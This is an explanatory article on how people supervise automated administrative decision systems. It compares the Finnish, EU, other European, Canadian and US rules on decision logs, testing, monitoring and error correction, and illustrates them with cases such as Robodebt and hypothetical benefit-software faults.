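# Human supervision of automated administrative decision systems: periodic checks, error reports and the handling of malfunctions

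## What does it mean for a human to supervise an automated administrative decision system?

An automated administrative decision is a public authority's decision in an individual case that software produces without an official approving it. Authorities issue such decisions on taxes, child benefit, residence permits, customs declarations and driving licences, mostly where the volume is large and the facts are plain. Swedish agencies have done so since the 1970s, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The 13 agencies that answered its survey made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software alone produced 121 million of them, and none involved artificial intelligence.

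Human supervision of an automated administrative decision system means that people monitor the system, judge its decisions and can correct, override or stop it. Much of the literature calls this human oversight. Supervision is fairly easy to define when an official reads each decision before it goes out, but harder when no official sees the decision before the recipient does.

### Decisions that no official sees

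In Finland, for example, the national social insurance institution, Kela, awards child benefit without human input when it can settle the matter by applying the legislation to undisputed facts. The decision includes a note that it was automated and instructions for an appeal. The party (the person or organisation whose rights or duties the case concerns) can therefore tell that no official looked at the file. Kela also automatically refuses social assistance when an applicant has not sent in bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automated processing.

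The software behind these decisions follows processing rules that people write in advance. For example, a rule might pay the standard amount if the child is below the age limit and lives in the country. Finnish Customs also uses such rules, and no learning AI. It issued around 3.76 million decisions in 2022, 96% of them automatically.

Developers build a learned model by feeding past cases into a training procedure, which sets the numerical weights that later turn an applicant's data into a score or a category. Nobody writes those weights as a rule, so nobody can compare them with the statute, and the supervisor has to work mainly from the results. When a system uses written rules instead, the fault is usually in the translation from statute to code, in the input data, or in a situation that the drafters did not foresee, and a competent reader can in principle find it. The agencies in the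 Swedish audit named the translation of legislation into code as a critical factor.

Software may also advise an official, who then makes the decision. Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a machine-learning model since 2020 to help direct its services to jobseekers. Officials still formally decide who gets more personal support, but they must give separate reasons if they depart from the model's recommendation, according to Finér's (2026) summary in *Raportti* of a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, does not count automation that only assists in a decision as automated decision-making.

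In daily work, the line between automated and human decisions is less firm. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over suspects scored by a risk tool, but often followed the score. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes this case. The briefing, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, advises presuming automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and supervising the system as if it ran alone.

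### Case review and system check

Authorities automate decisions because their staff cannot read every case. The Finnish Tax Administration estimates that without automation it would need roughly 2,000 more person-years of work annually, at a cost of at least €110 million. Automation also changes which cases the remaining staff see. At Nav, the Norwegian welfare administration, one employee could once handle over a hundred sickness benefit cases a day. Finér reports that the number fell below ten after software took over the easier decisions, because the cases left for people take longer. Officials then spend their days on exceptions and may never see a fault in the ordinary cases.

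In a case review, an official examines one decision, whereas a system check tests whether the system as a whole decides correctly.

A hypothetical benefits agency automatically decides 200,000 applications a year, about 548 a day. Its system has a hidden fault that causes no crash and sets off no alarm. Each year, the fault gives the wrong result to 50 applicants who share custody of a child. That is one wrong decision in 4,000, or about one a week.

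Suppose software miscalculates a benefit for 50 families with shared custody, and one of them appeals. An official reviews the case, recalculates the benefit correctly and pays the difference. The other 49 families still have the wrong decision, and because the fault is still in the software, another family gets one the following week. A system check would have examined how the software treats shared custody in all applications. When nobody sees the individual cases, people have to supervise the system itself, and case reviews become one of their sources of information.

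In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation, argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. The EDPS quotes her on this point.

### Before, during and after

The moment at which people step in varies from country to country. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares legal systems from Estonia to China and identifies three models:

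- **Ex-ante supervision:** people design, approve and test the system before the authority puts it into use.
- **In-itinere supervision** (Latin for "on the way"): people monitor the running system and can intervene.
- **Ex-post supervision:** a person reviews the output before the authority issues the final decision.

An authority can combine them, but the ex-post model is hard to reconcile with full automation. If an official reviews every output before it becomes final, the decision is no longer automated in the strict sense, and Ferrari Zumbini would call it hybrid. A 2025 Italian law takes this approach and, on her reading, effectively excludes fully automated acts by public authorities. At the invented agency, by contrast, review can only happen after the applicant has received the decision. For such systems, she wants the strongest possible safeguards before and after the decision,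 with rigorous testing and strict limits on use beforehand, and easy ways to contest decisions and regular reviews of outcomes afterwards. She reads United Kingdom common law similarly, as not requiring an employee to check every mass decision but requiring the authority to have quality control, sampling or at least a human appeal.

The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect. Following Sterz and colleagues (2024), it defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

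When software makes 548 decisions a day and nobody reads them, real-time supervision is largely limited to watching totals and diverting certain kinds of case to an official before the software decides them. Totals would not reveal the custody fault, because even if all 50 errors were refusals, they would raise the yearly refusal rate by only 0.025 percentage points. Testing before launch would catch the fault only if somebody thought to include a family with shared custody in the test cases.

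### "Can be supervised" and "is supervised"

An automated decision system can be supervised if its software and the organisation around it allow people to find and correct its errors. Evidence that they allow this is not evidence that anyone actually supervises the system, which depends on what people do.

It is easy to confuse software that runs properly with software that makes correct decisions, as a 2020 audit by the Swedish National Audit Office illustrates. The office looked closely at three agencies, responsible for social insurance, tax and transport. All three systematically checked that their IT systems worked, using automatic controls in the software and further controls by case officers. But they did only limited follow-up on whether fully automated decisions were correct, and the office concluded that they lacked a good enough basis for detecting and correcting wrong ones. The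 agencies may have improved since.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and the understanding to override the automated debt notices. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Conversely, an authority sometimes names a supervisor in a job description but gives that person no way to find problems or change anything. Even a conscientious supervisor then cannot supervise the system.

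### Five conditions

What the means consist of becomes clear if one follows the custody fault from first suspicion to repair. Somebody has to reconstruct how the software reached a result, and somebody has to recognise that the result is wrong in law. An official then needs hours to investigate and the power to act on the findings. The agency has to prevent next week's error, and it has to put right the decisions that have already gone out. Each step presupposes a condition:

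1. Decisions leave a usable log.
2. Someone understands the rules.
3. Someone has time and authority.
4. The authority can stop or bypass the system.
5. The authority can correct past decisions.

The EDPS borrows a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who require the operator to have the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override a decision, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks. Most of this overlaps with the first four of the five conditions above. The five leave out intentions because intentions affect whether people use the means they have, which was the problem with Robodebt. Sterz and colleagues do not list past decisions separately, which fits a concern with intervening before the output takes effect. Under full automation, however, the wrong decisions have usually gone out before anyone suspects a fault.

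A decision log is the stored record of the data, rules and steps behind each decision. Ferrari Zumbini likens such records to the minutes and files of traditional proceedings, because the authority must be able to retrace the steps and locate the problem if a citizen reports an error. The log must also be usable, and the Swedish auditors found automated decisions with no clear and readable documentation. If the invented agency stores only the outcome and the date, an official can confirm only that a parent received a refusal. If the log leaves out the custody arrangement, nobody can search for the other 49.

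Supervising an automated decision system requires understanding how its rules produce outcomes, because someone who cannot connect an outcome with a rule has no grounds for calling the outcome wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* describes a caseworker in the French welfare administration who told people in trouble with its request-handling system, "there's nothing you can do, it's the algorithm's fault." According to Ferrari Zumbini, Dutch law lets an algorithm decide but requires officials to understand the decision and be able to explain it. In practice, this knowledge is often split. At the invented agency, a lawyer may find the result for a separated family odd but be unable to read the code, while a programmer sees code that runs exactly as specified. The fault becomes visible only when one person, or two people in conversation, can compare the rule with the law.

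Human supervisors need enough time and authority to correct an automated system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under such pressure, people easily accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which researchers call automation bias. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external expert advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

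A human supervisor can stop an automated system or bypass it for some cases. Estonia permits extensive automation but requires human intervention once the algorithm can no longer safeguard values such as privacy or the correctness of the decision. Ferrari Zumbini calls this a sort of emergency brake. Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making* describes a bypass at the Finnish Legal Register Centre, where a matter that fails the conditions for automation goes to a human. The EDPS warns that a system may keep deciding even at high levels of uncertainty if its designers built in no mechanism for handing the case over.

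The invented agency could halt the whole system, but that would hold up 548 decisions a day to prevent one wrong decision a week, while families wait for money the agency owes them. Managers will understandably hesitate to do this. Sending only the shared-custody applications to an official would delay far fewer decisions, but the system must have a way to divert them and the agency must still employ people who can decide such cases by hand. If the agency can do neither, it will keep issuing decisions it knows to be wrong.

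Supervision includes correcting past errors. In Denmark, a software error cut many recipients' benefits under a rule about hours worked in the previous year. Municipalities then had to check every case manually, which took 30 minutes to three hours each, according to AlgorithmWatch. At that rate, a hypothetical agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year would need 100,000 to 600,000 hours to check them all. If an error affected 50 families and the agency could identify them by searching its log, checking their cases would take 25 to 150 hours. The agency also needs the legal power and technical means to reopen decisions on its own initiative. If it can reopen them only on appeal, families who never noticed the error keep the wrong result.

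## What does the law require once the system is running?

Most laws on automated decisions give the person affected a right to learn that software made the decision, and often a right to have an official look at the case again. Neither right obliges the authority to examine its software. The invented agency with the custody fault could respect both rights and still decide next week's application wrongly. The question for each law is therefore whether it requires checks of the system or only human involvement in individual cases.

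Finnish law expressly requires checks of the system. Two acts on automated decisions came into force on 1 May 2023. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), published in Finlex, the Finnish state's legal database, amends the Administrative Procedure Act and specifies which cases software may decide. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) amends the Information Management Act and sets out how authorities must document, test, monitor and correct an automated procedure. Both acts also bind private bodies that perform public tasks, such as insurers handling statutory claims. Systems already in use had 18 months to comply, so the rules have applied in full since November 2024.

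### Which cases software may decide in Finland

The acts followed several failed attempts. Regeringen, the Finnish government, says in its 2022 bill that Parliament had received four earlier proposals for automation in particular fields, and that the Constitutional Law Committee found their limits too vague. In 2019 the committee called for a review of the general legislation. It also insisted that any automated procedure be carefully supervised and open to legal control.

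Section 53 e of the Administrative Procedure Act covers decisions that close a case without a natural person reviewing and approving them. Software may make such a decision if nothing in the case calls for individual assessment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, a tax official might judge whether a taxpayer's reasons justify a deduction and enter the answer, and software then completes the tax decision. Oikeusrekisterikeskus lists both situations for its own services.

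To find suitable cases, the authority looks for types that recur with the same essential features and that it would always decide by the same rule. This is easy when the statute is precise; otherwise the authority has to settle the interpretation beforehand. It may rely on its established practice or set a threshold, such as an income above which applicants in a given situation always meet a criterion. The authority therefore makes much of the legal judgement before the first application arrives. If the invented agency's lawyers treat all parents of a child under the age limit as one type, they have already decided the cases of separated parents, possibly without noticing.

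An authority cannot avoid these rules by having a clerk confirm whatever the software proposes. According to the government, a decision remains automated if the person approving it merely clicks to confirm, without going through its substance and checking that it is correct. The Article 29 Working Party, a former body of EU data protection authorities, took the same view of people who routinely apply automatic profiles without influencing the result. Austrian law puts more weight on form and requires an authorised person to approve and sign written decisions. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the signature, though merely formal, shows that somebody is responsible.

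If an officer properly reviews each decision, as with the drafts that software prepares at PRH, the Finnish rules do not apply to the system. The statutory duty to monitor automated procedures therefore does not cover such software, even though a fault in it can mislead every officer who relies on it.

Section 53 e also forbids software from deciding a request for review, an internal complaint in which a party asks the authority to reconsider its decision. Under section 53 f, an authority may automate decisions about people only if they can request a review of every part of the decision free of charge. A special exception allows Finnish Customs to use software to approve a request for review, but an official must issue any refusal.

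Another exception lets the authority automate decisions that grant a party's claim, even if the party has no route to a review, as long as the claim concerns nobody else. This makes sense as protection for the individual, since few people want to contest a decision in their favour, but it removes a source of information about faults. If the custody fault paid 50 families too much, probably none of them would complain, and the agency would have to find the error by checking the system.

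Some favourable decisions, such as certain register entries, produce no written document. In these cases, Section 53 g requires the authority to tell the party which data the software used, so that the party can at least notice a wrong entry.

### Rules that a person has written in advance

Every automated decision in Finland must be based on processing rules, which the Information Management Act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer automatic data processing. The government takes this to mean an expert's description, in ordinary language or as a flow chart, of how the conditions in the statute become steps in the processing, rather than the program code. The rules also determine which cases enter the automated procedure and which leave it to be handled by an official.

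This definition rules out learned models as decision-makers. Suppose an authority trains a model on past applications for sickness benefit and decides in advance to grant the benefit to applicants who score above 0.8. A person set that threshold, but nobody wrote down why one new applicant scores 0.83 and another 0.76. The government holds that the authority must be able to describe the decision itself as a rule, which excludes techniques that work with probabilities. The term "machine learning" appears only in the explanation of the bill, not in the act, so the exclusion depends on how one reads the words "drawn up in advance by a natural person". It is hard to see how a trained model could satisfy them. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, states that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

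The exclusion covers only the decision that closes the case. Officials may still use automated support when they investigate a matter or prepare a draft. An official could therefore use a learned model's advice on the one point that needs individual assessment, and software could then close the case by applying written rules. The model's influence on the result would depend on how critically the official treats its advice.

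Written rules also help supervisors, because a lawyer who cannot read code can read a flow chart and ask where the separated parents are.

### From statute to rules to software

Faults can arise when lawyers turn the statute into rules or when programmers turn the rules into software. The Information Management Act deals with these two steps separately.

Section 28 a requires the authority to document the rules clearly and completely enough to show that they are lawful. The documents must explain how the authority prevents discrimination, investigates the case and hears the party, and how it gives reasons or why it may omit them. Someone inside the authority must check that the content is lawful before approving it, and that person's name goes on the document.

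The same section requires the authority to be able to show, for at least five years after a decision, which processing rules decided the case and at which stages a person took part. The government left authorities free to keep this information in a log, in the case register or elsewhere.

This is less than a full decision log, because the provision does not mention the data used in the decision. An official at the invented agency could establish that the system applied version 12 of the benefit rules when it refused an application in March. The official would have to get the custody arrangement from the case file, and could find the other affected families only if the agency can search those files.

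The authority must keep the documents that describe the rules for longer, until five years from the start of the calendar year after it retires the procedure. If an agency decides a case in June 2025 and retires the system in 2032, it must keep the rules until the end of 2037, but from June 2030 it may discard the evidence that links them to the case. If somebody discovers the custody fault in 2031, the agency will still have every version of its rules but may have to infer from dates which version decided which case.

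Section 28 b concerns the software. Before launch, and whenever it changes the procedure in use, the authority must make sure that the procedure matches the documentation. It must also ensure that automatically produced letters use good language. In its bill, the government mentions a fixed penalty notice that the police issued partly in Finnish to a Swedish speaker because, they said, their computer system was not quite finished.

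The test compares the software with the rules, not with the statute. The government reasoned that one cannot generally expect testers to have the legal expertise for a comparison with the statute, which is the job of the person who approves the rules. This division of labour is sensible, but the test will not catch a mistake in the rules. If the agency's rules misstate the law on shared custody, for example, software that implements them correctly will pass every test.

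Section 28 f requires suitable technical measures, chosen after a risk assessment, to ensure that the data used for automated decisions are correct and up to date.

### Monitoring the decisions and correcting errors

Once the system is running, section 28 c requires the authority to monitor the quality of automatically decided cases and the correctness of their content, and to manage the risks of the procedure. Only making sure that the software runs without technical faults, as the three Swedish agencies mostly did when auditors examined them in 2020, would not be enough, because the standard is the correctness of the decision itself.

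The government considered the duty necessary because testing can give only reasonable certainty. Several people and organisations often build a system together, and nobody can reasonably expect them to find every fault before launch.

When an error comes to light that could affect the content of a decision, the authority must take corrective measures without delay, even if there is no proof that anybody has lost money. It must also document the error, its effects and the measures it took. An agency that has found the custody fault cannot describe the effects properly without knowing which families received wrong decisions, so in practice this duty leads it to search its past cases. Section 28 c refers to separate legislation on correcting those decisions and does not itself oblige the agency to reopen them.

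The government proposed a binding quality-control plan with concrete, repeated measures. Its explanation of the bill mentioned reviewing event logs and checking samples of the documents the system produces. The government also expected the authority, depending on the fault, to take the procedure or its faulty part out of use until it was repaired. Riksdagen, the Finnish parliament, adopted a shorter text without the plan, and the act does not mention samples, intervals or withdrawal from use.

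An authority can hardly monitor whether its decisions are correct without examining some of them, and stopping a faulty procedure can be the corrective measure a situation requires. But the authority chooses how often to check and how many cases to examine. The law sets no minimum for either, so a supervisor who asks for more staff time cannot cite one. Periodic checks are therefore one way to comply with section 28 c, but the section does not require them.

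### The formal decision to adopt the system

Before an authority starts an automated procedure, section 28 d requires it to make a formal decision to do so. The decision must explain why the procedure meets the legal conditions and list the documents it is based on. It must also give the planned starting date, the name of the decision-maker and a contact for questions. Under section 28 e, the authority publishes the decision on its website.

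Some later changes require a new decision. The government counts adjustments to a price index and corrections of technical faults as minor, so the authority only has to check and document them. But if software takes over a stage that an official used to handle, the authority has to reconsider whether the case type qualifies for automation.

A party cannot appeal against the adoption decision itself, but when appealing against her own benefit decision she can argue that the adoption decision was unlawful. An authority that automates without an adoption decision commits a procedural error. An individual appeal can therefore raise some issues that concern the system as a whole. For a supervisor, the adoption decision is mainly useful as a baseline, since it shows which documents described the system on a given day.

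### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities usually need such a law, and Finland wrote section 53 e partly to provide one.

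When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, the article leaves the safeguards to the legislator. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the preamble, lists the same safeguards and adds an explanation of the decision. Each safeguard applies only to the decision about the person who invokes it. A separated parent can have an official reconsider her own application, but she cannot use Article 22 to make the agency test how its software treats other separated parents.

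The recital recommends measures to correct inaccuracies and keep the risk of error low, which comes closer to a system check. A recital can guide the interpretation of a binding article, but it does not itself create a duty. Article 22 also protects only natural persons, so it does not help a company that loses its VAT registration through a software fault.

### The EU AI Act

Much of the software that issues administrative decisions falls outside the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people to execute operations automatically. A program that checks a child's age and residence and then pays a fixed sum is therefore excluded.

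The same recital, however, counts logic-based and knowledge-based approaches as AI if they draw inferences from encoded knowledge. An expert system that combines many encoded legal propositions and reaches conclusions that no one spelled out beforehand might therefore fall under the act.

Finnish law and the AI Act distinguish rule-based systems from learned models in nearly the same way. Finnish law allows only rule-based systems to decide alone, and these will usually not be AI under the act because a person has written their rules in advance. A learned model is AI under the act and may not decide alone in Finland, so authorities there would use it mainly to support officials.

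The duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the act lists particular uses as high-risk, including assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Ferrari Zumbini's claim that the act classifies the algorithmic systems used by authorities as high-risk is broader than this list.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people *can* oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

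Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this context the authority that uses the system. The authority must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other legislation provides otherwise. This minimum is much shorter than the five years in Finland. If a fault went unnoticed for a year, an authority that kept logs for only six months would have lost those from the first half of that year.

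Article 26 thus requires people to monitor the system as a whole, checking it against the provider's instructions and for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is different from checking whether a model applies national benefit law correctly. One wrong payment a week might never look like such a risk, even though each one is unlawful.

No authority has to comply with these two articles yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

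### Other European countries

Germany mainly restricts what authorities may automate. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, software may issue an administrative act without human involvement if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The section limits the kind of decision, not the technology, so unlike the Finnish act it does not require a person to write the rules. Ferrari Zumbini adds that when a party provides relevant information the software cannot evaluate, the authority must consider it separately. This brings a person into those cases. Section 35a does not require anyone to check the running system, although German tax law provides for officials to examine randomly selected cases.

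Law 132/2025, the Italian law that reserves decisions for people, also obliges authorities to make their use of AI traceable. In Ferrari Zumbini's reading, this includes keeping records of the data processed and the intermediate results. This duty makes it possible to check a system but does not require a check. According to her, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, went further in some early rulings and recommended frequent tests, updates and, where necessary, adjustments to the algorithm. This older case law still governs software that follows purely written rules, because the 2025 law takes its definition of AI from the AI Act.

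In early 2026, Estonia had no general rule on automated decisions, and individual statutes authorised them field by field (Nyman-Metcalf 2026, *Estonia*). The unemployment insurance fund, for example, has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused applications automatically since February 2023. The government's strategy for 2024–2026 announced general provisions in the Administrative Procedure Act, but these were still only planned when Nyman-Metcalf wrote.

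Estonian courts have partly filled the gap. They have upheld automated decisions in several disputes, including forestry cases, but have insisted that the authority is responsible for the result. In a 2023 case about school places, a court in Tallinn held that whoever commissions a tool sets its parameters and is responsible for them. If the authority described the task wrongly to the developers, it must correct the outcome.

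This responsibility does not include a duty to look for errors. Even the duty to intervene is uncertain. Ferrari Zumbini describes human intervention as a mandatory emergency brake, but Nyman-Metcalf infers from the case law only that it may be necessary. Estonia's data exchange system, X-Road, records who looked at which data and when. A supervisor can use those records to detect improper access, but not to find out which rule decided a case.

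The United Kingdom and the Netherlands rely largely on general principles. British authorities may use algorithms unless a rule forbids it, but a court can intervene if software applies a rigid rule where Parliament wanted an official to weigh each case. No statute requires decision logs, but an authority has good reason to keep them because it may have to explain in court how its system works. On Ferrari Zumbini's reading, a human appeal can replace quality control or sampling, so an authority that offers only an appeal may satisfy the law without ever checking its system.

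Dutch authorities must be able to explain an automated decision and must disclose the data and assumptions behind it. But an authority can explain a decision accurately even if the rule it applied was wrong. Ferrari Zumbini's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families faced unfounded accusations of fraud. The unfairness appeared only when people looked at the overall pattern, including its disproportionate effect on foreigners. The court she describes examined that pattern after the damage was done, and no general rule had required the authority to examine it earlier.

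### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets separate requirements for monitoring and human involvement. The Treasury Board, which sets administrative policy for the federal government, issued it in 2019 and has since amended it. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, whether it uses written rules or machine learning. Before launch, a department completes an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the possible effects on people are more serious.

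Departments must monitor the outcomes of every system within the directive's scope, whatever its level, for unintended results and for compliance with the law. The directive resembles section 28 c in this respect, but it also covers systems in which an official makes the final decision. The directive is an internal policy of the federal government, not a statute, so it does not bind provinces or municipalities.

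In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, continuously monitor their performance and possible harm, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people access to a human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in justified cases. Ferrari Zumbini describes the change from the Biden to the Trump administration as a radical reduction of human oversight, but the memorandum is less drastic than this description suggests.

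The memorandum covers the system as well as the individual case, but its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. The AI Act largely excludes such software too, so neither applies to an ordinary benefits calculator.

### The laws compared

The law therefore provides the least protection for the most ordinary systems. For example, the AI Act does not apply to software that pays child benefit by written rules. In an EU country without legislation like Finland's, Article 22 helps only parents who object to decisions in their own cases. The authority must still act lawfully, but that general duty does not specify when or how officials should look for errors.

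| Law | Does it require checks of the system? | Does it require a person in the individual case? | Does it cover software with written rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, sections 28 a–28 d and 53 e | Yes. Authorities must monitor correctness and correct errors promptly, but choose the method and interval | For points that need individual assessment, and generally when a party requests a review | Yes, and only such software may decide alone |
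| GDPR, Article 22 | No, although recital 71 recommends measures against error | Yes, as a safeguard for the person affected; national law sets the details for authorities | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, measured against the provider's instructions; from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III | People must be able to override outputs, but need not review every case | Mostly no |
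| Germany, section 35a | No; tax law has its own rules | Yes, wherever the authority has discretion or a margin of judgement | Yes |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Not expressly; it requires traceability | Yes, a person decides | No |
| Estonia, sector laws and case law | No general duty | Sometimes, if software cannot safeguard important values | Yes |
| United Kingdom, general principles | Not necessarily; a human appeal may be enough | Not in every case | Yes |
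| Netherlands, general principles | No general duty, but officials must be able to explain the system's reasoning | No general duty | Yes |
| Canada, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* | Yes, departments must monitor outcomes | Yes, at impact levels III and IV | Yes |
| United States, memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Suitable oversight, and a human review or appeal where appropriate | No |

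## Who carries out the supervision?

Laws that require monitoring place the duty on the authority as a whole. In practice, the authority learns of a fault only if someone notices it and tells a person who can act. The people who know the law, those who know the software and those who can stop it usually work in different departments, and some work for an outside company. Each can do their job well while the system continues to issue wrong decisions.

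### What each role can see and change

Caseworkers decide the applications that the software cannot, and they answer complaints. They know people's circumstances, can correct individual decisions and sometimes notice a pattern. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of an assessor who notices that an algorithm disproportionately flags people with a certain level of education. But caseworkers mostly see cases that have left the automated route. If three separated parents complain in one month, a caseworker cannot tell whether the software got only their cases wrong or hundreds of others too.

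IT staff can look at all the decisions at once, along with the code and any error messages. They can tell when the program departs from its specification, the written description of what it should do, including the processing rules for automated decisions. For example, if the rules say that child benefit starts in the month of birth but the program starts it a month later, a programmer can find and fix the fault without knowing any benefits law. If the rules themselves name the wrong month, it takes a lawyer or an experienced caseworker to notice the error by comparing them with the statute.

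An outside supplier often wrote the program and may be the only one able to change it. If several authorities use the same product, the supplier may hear of a fault from one customer long before the others discover it. But the supplier's developers do not decide cases, and they cannot settle how an authority should interpret its own statute.

The head of the authority sees overall figures for decisions issued, waiting times, appeals and costs. The head can hire people, change priorities and halt the system, but has to rely on others to judge whether a rule is lawful or a program is correct. It is therefore important that the head understands what a fault in an automated system looks like, and that a normal appeal rate does not rule one out. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes training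 on oversight for top management.

The official responsible for the system's quality and the handling of its errors has to bring the lawyers and programmers together. She can order a test, ask for a change to the rules and, if the authority has given her the power, shut down part of the system. She will rarely know the law as well as the lawyers or the code as well as the programmers, so much of her work is asking both groups the same questions.

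### A fault that neither lawyers nor programmers would find

Some faults arise from a mismatch between the rules and the program. For example, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when a person's address is kept secret for their protection.

Suppose a benefits agency pays child benefit only for children who live in the country. Its lawyers write a rule that an application must be refused if the child has no registered address there. The software gets the address from the population register, which sends an empty field when a family has moved abroad, but also when a family's address is secret, for instance because a former partner has threatened them. The software therefore refuses families with secret addresses as if they had emigrated.

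The lawyer reads the rule and finds it correct, because a family with a secret address does have a registered address. She cannot tell from the rule how the register transmits that address. The programmer knows that some fields arrive empty and that the program then refuses the application, as the rule seems to require. He has tested this with an invented case and got the result he expected. He does not know that a field can also be empty because the address is secret, or that the law entitles these families to the benefit.

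Suppose 300 applications a year arrive with an empty field, 240 from families who have left the country and 60 from families with a secret address. The programmer could count them in minutes but wouldn't know why the number mattered, while the lawyer could explain why the 60 families should get the money but has never heard of the empty fields. Somebody can discover the fault by asking both of them when the field can be empty. The agency can then send all 300 applications, about six a week, to an official who can find out which families still live in the country.

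The Finnish safeguards might all work as intended and still miss this fault. The person who approves the rules would find them lawful, and the pre-launch test would confirm that the software follows them. A data check might find no error either, since the register leaves the field empty on purpose.

To find such faults, lawyers and programmers need to go through the data fields together and ask what each possible value, including a missing one, means in law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a "team-in-the-loop" for decisions that require very specialised knowledge, in which the people who decide the substance work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. This recommendation concerns the review of individual decisions. The case for a team is even stronger when people check a whole system, because they have no single file in which they might notice an odd result.

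### Named people in Finland

Section 28 a of Finland's Information Management Act requires an authority to document how it divides tasks among the people responsible for its duties on automated decisions. Under section 28 b, the authority must name a person responsible for quality assurance, which takes place before launch and whenever the procedure changes. Under section 28 c, it must also name a person responsible for quality control and error handling while the system is running.

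If Parliament raises an income limit, for example, the person named for quality assurance must ensure that the software matches the amended rules before the authority uses them. If the software turns out to refuse families with secret addresses, the person named for quality control and errors handles the problem. Because the people who approved the rules and decided to adopt the system are also named, a party to a case or an auditor has up to four people to ask.

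The act, as Finlex published it in 2023, does not specify whether one person may hold several of these roles. A small authority may have to combine them. But someone who approved the software for use and later has to judge whether it works properly is partly judging their own work, and may be slow to conclude that it should never have been approved.

The act also does not specify any qualifications, working hours or powers for the people it requires authorities to name. The duty to correct errors without delay falls on the authority, so a named person who cannot order a correction herself has to persuade a superior who can.

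Under section 118 of the Finnish Constitution, officials are responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office. Public bodies also employ people who hold no office, and these may well include the people who test or maintain the software. When such employees carry out the act's duties on automated decisions, section 28 g applies the rules on officials' criminal liability to them, except for the penalty of removal from office. Section 28 g does not mention a supplier's staff.

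*Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022) recounts an earlier case that raised the concern about personal responsibility. After taxpayers complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman about incorrect tax decisions, the deputy ombudsman asked in 2018 how the tax administration's fully automated procedure worked, and concluded in 2019 that it lacked an appropriate and precise basis in law. If software decides and no official signs, a taxpayer can hardly identify the official who acted unlawfully. The Constitutional Law Committee twice raised the same concern about automated decisions at the Immigration Service.

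### Competent bodies in Spain

Spain assigns supervision to bodies instead of individuals. Article 41 of Law 40/2015, on the legal regime of the public sector, covers administrative acts that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. Before automating such acts, the authority must establish which body or bodies are competent to define the specifications and to handle programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control. It must also indicate which body is responsible if somebody challenges the act and, where appropriate, assign the audit of the information system and its source code.

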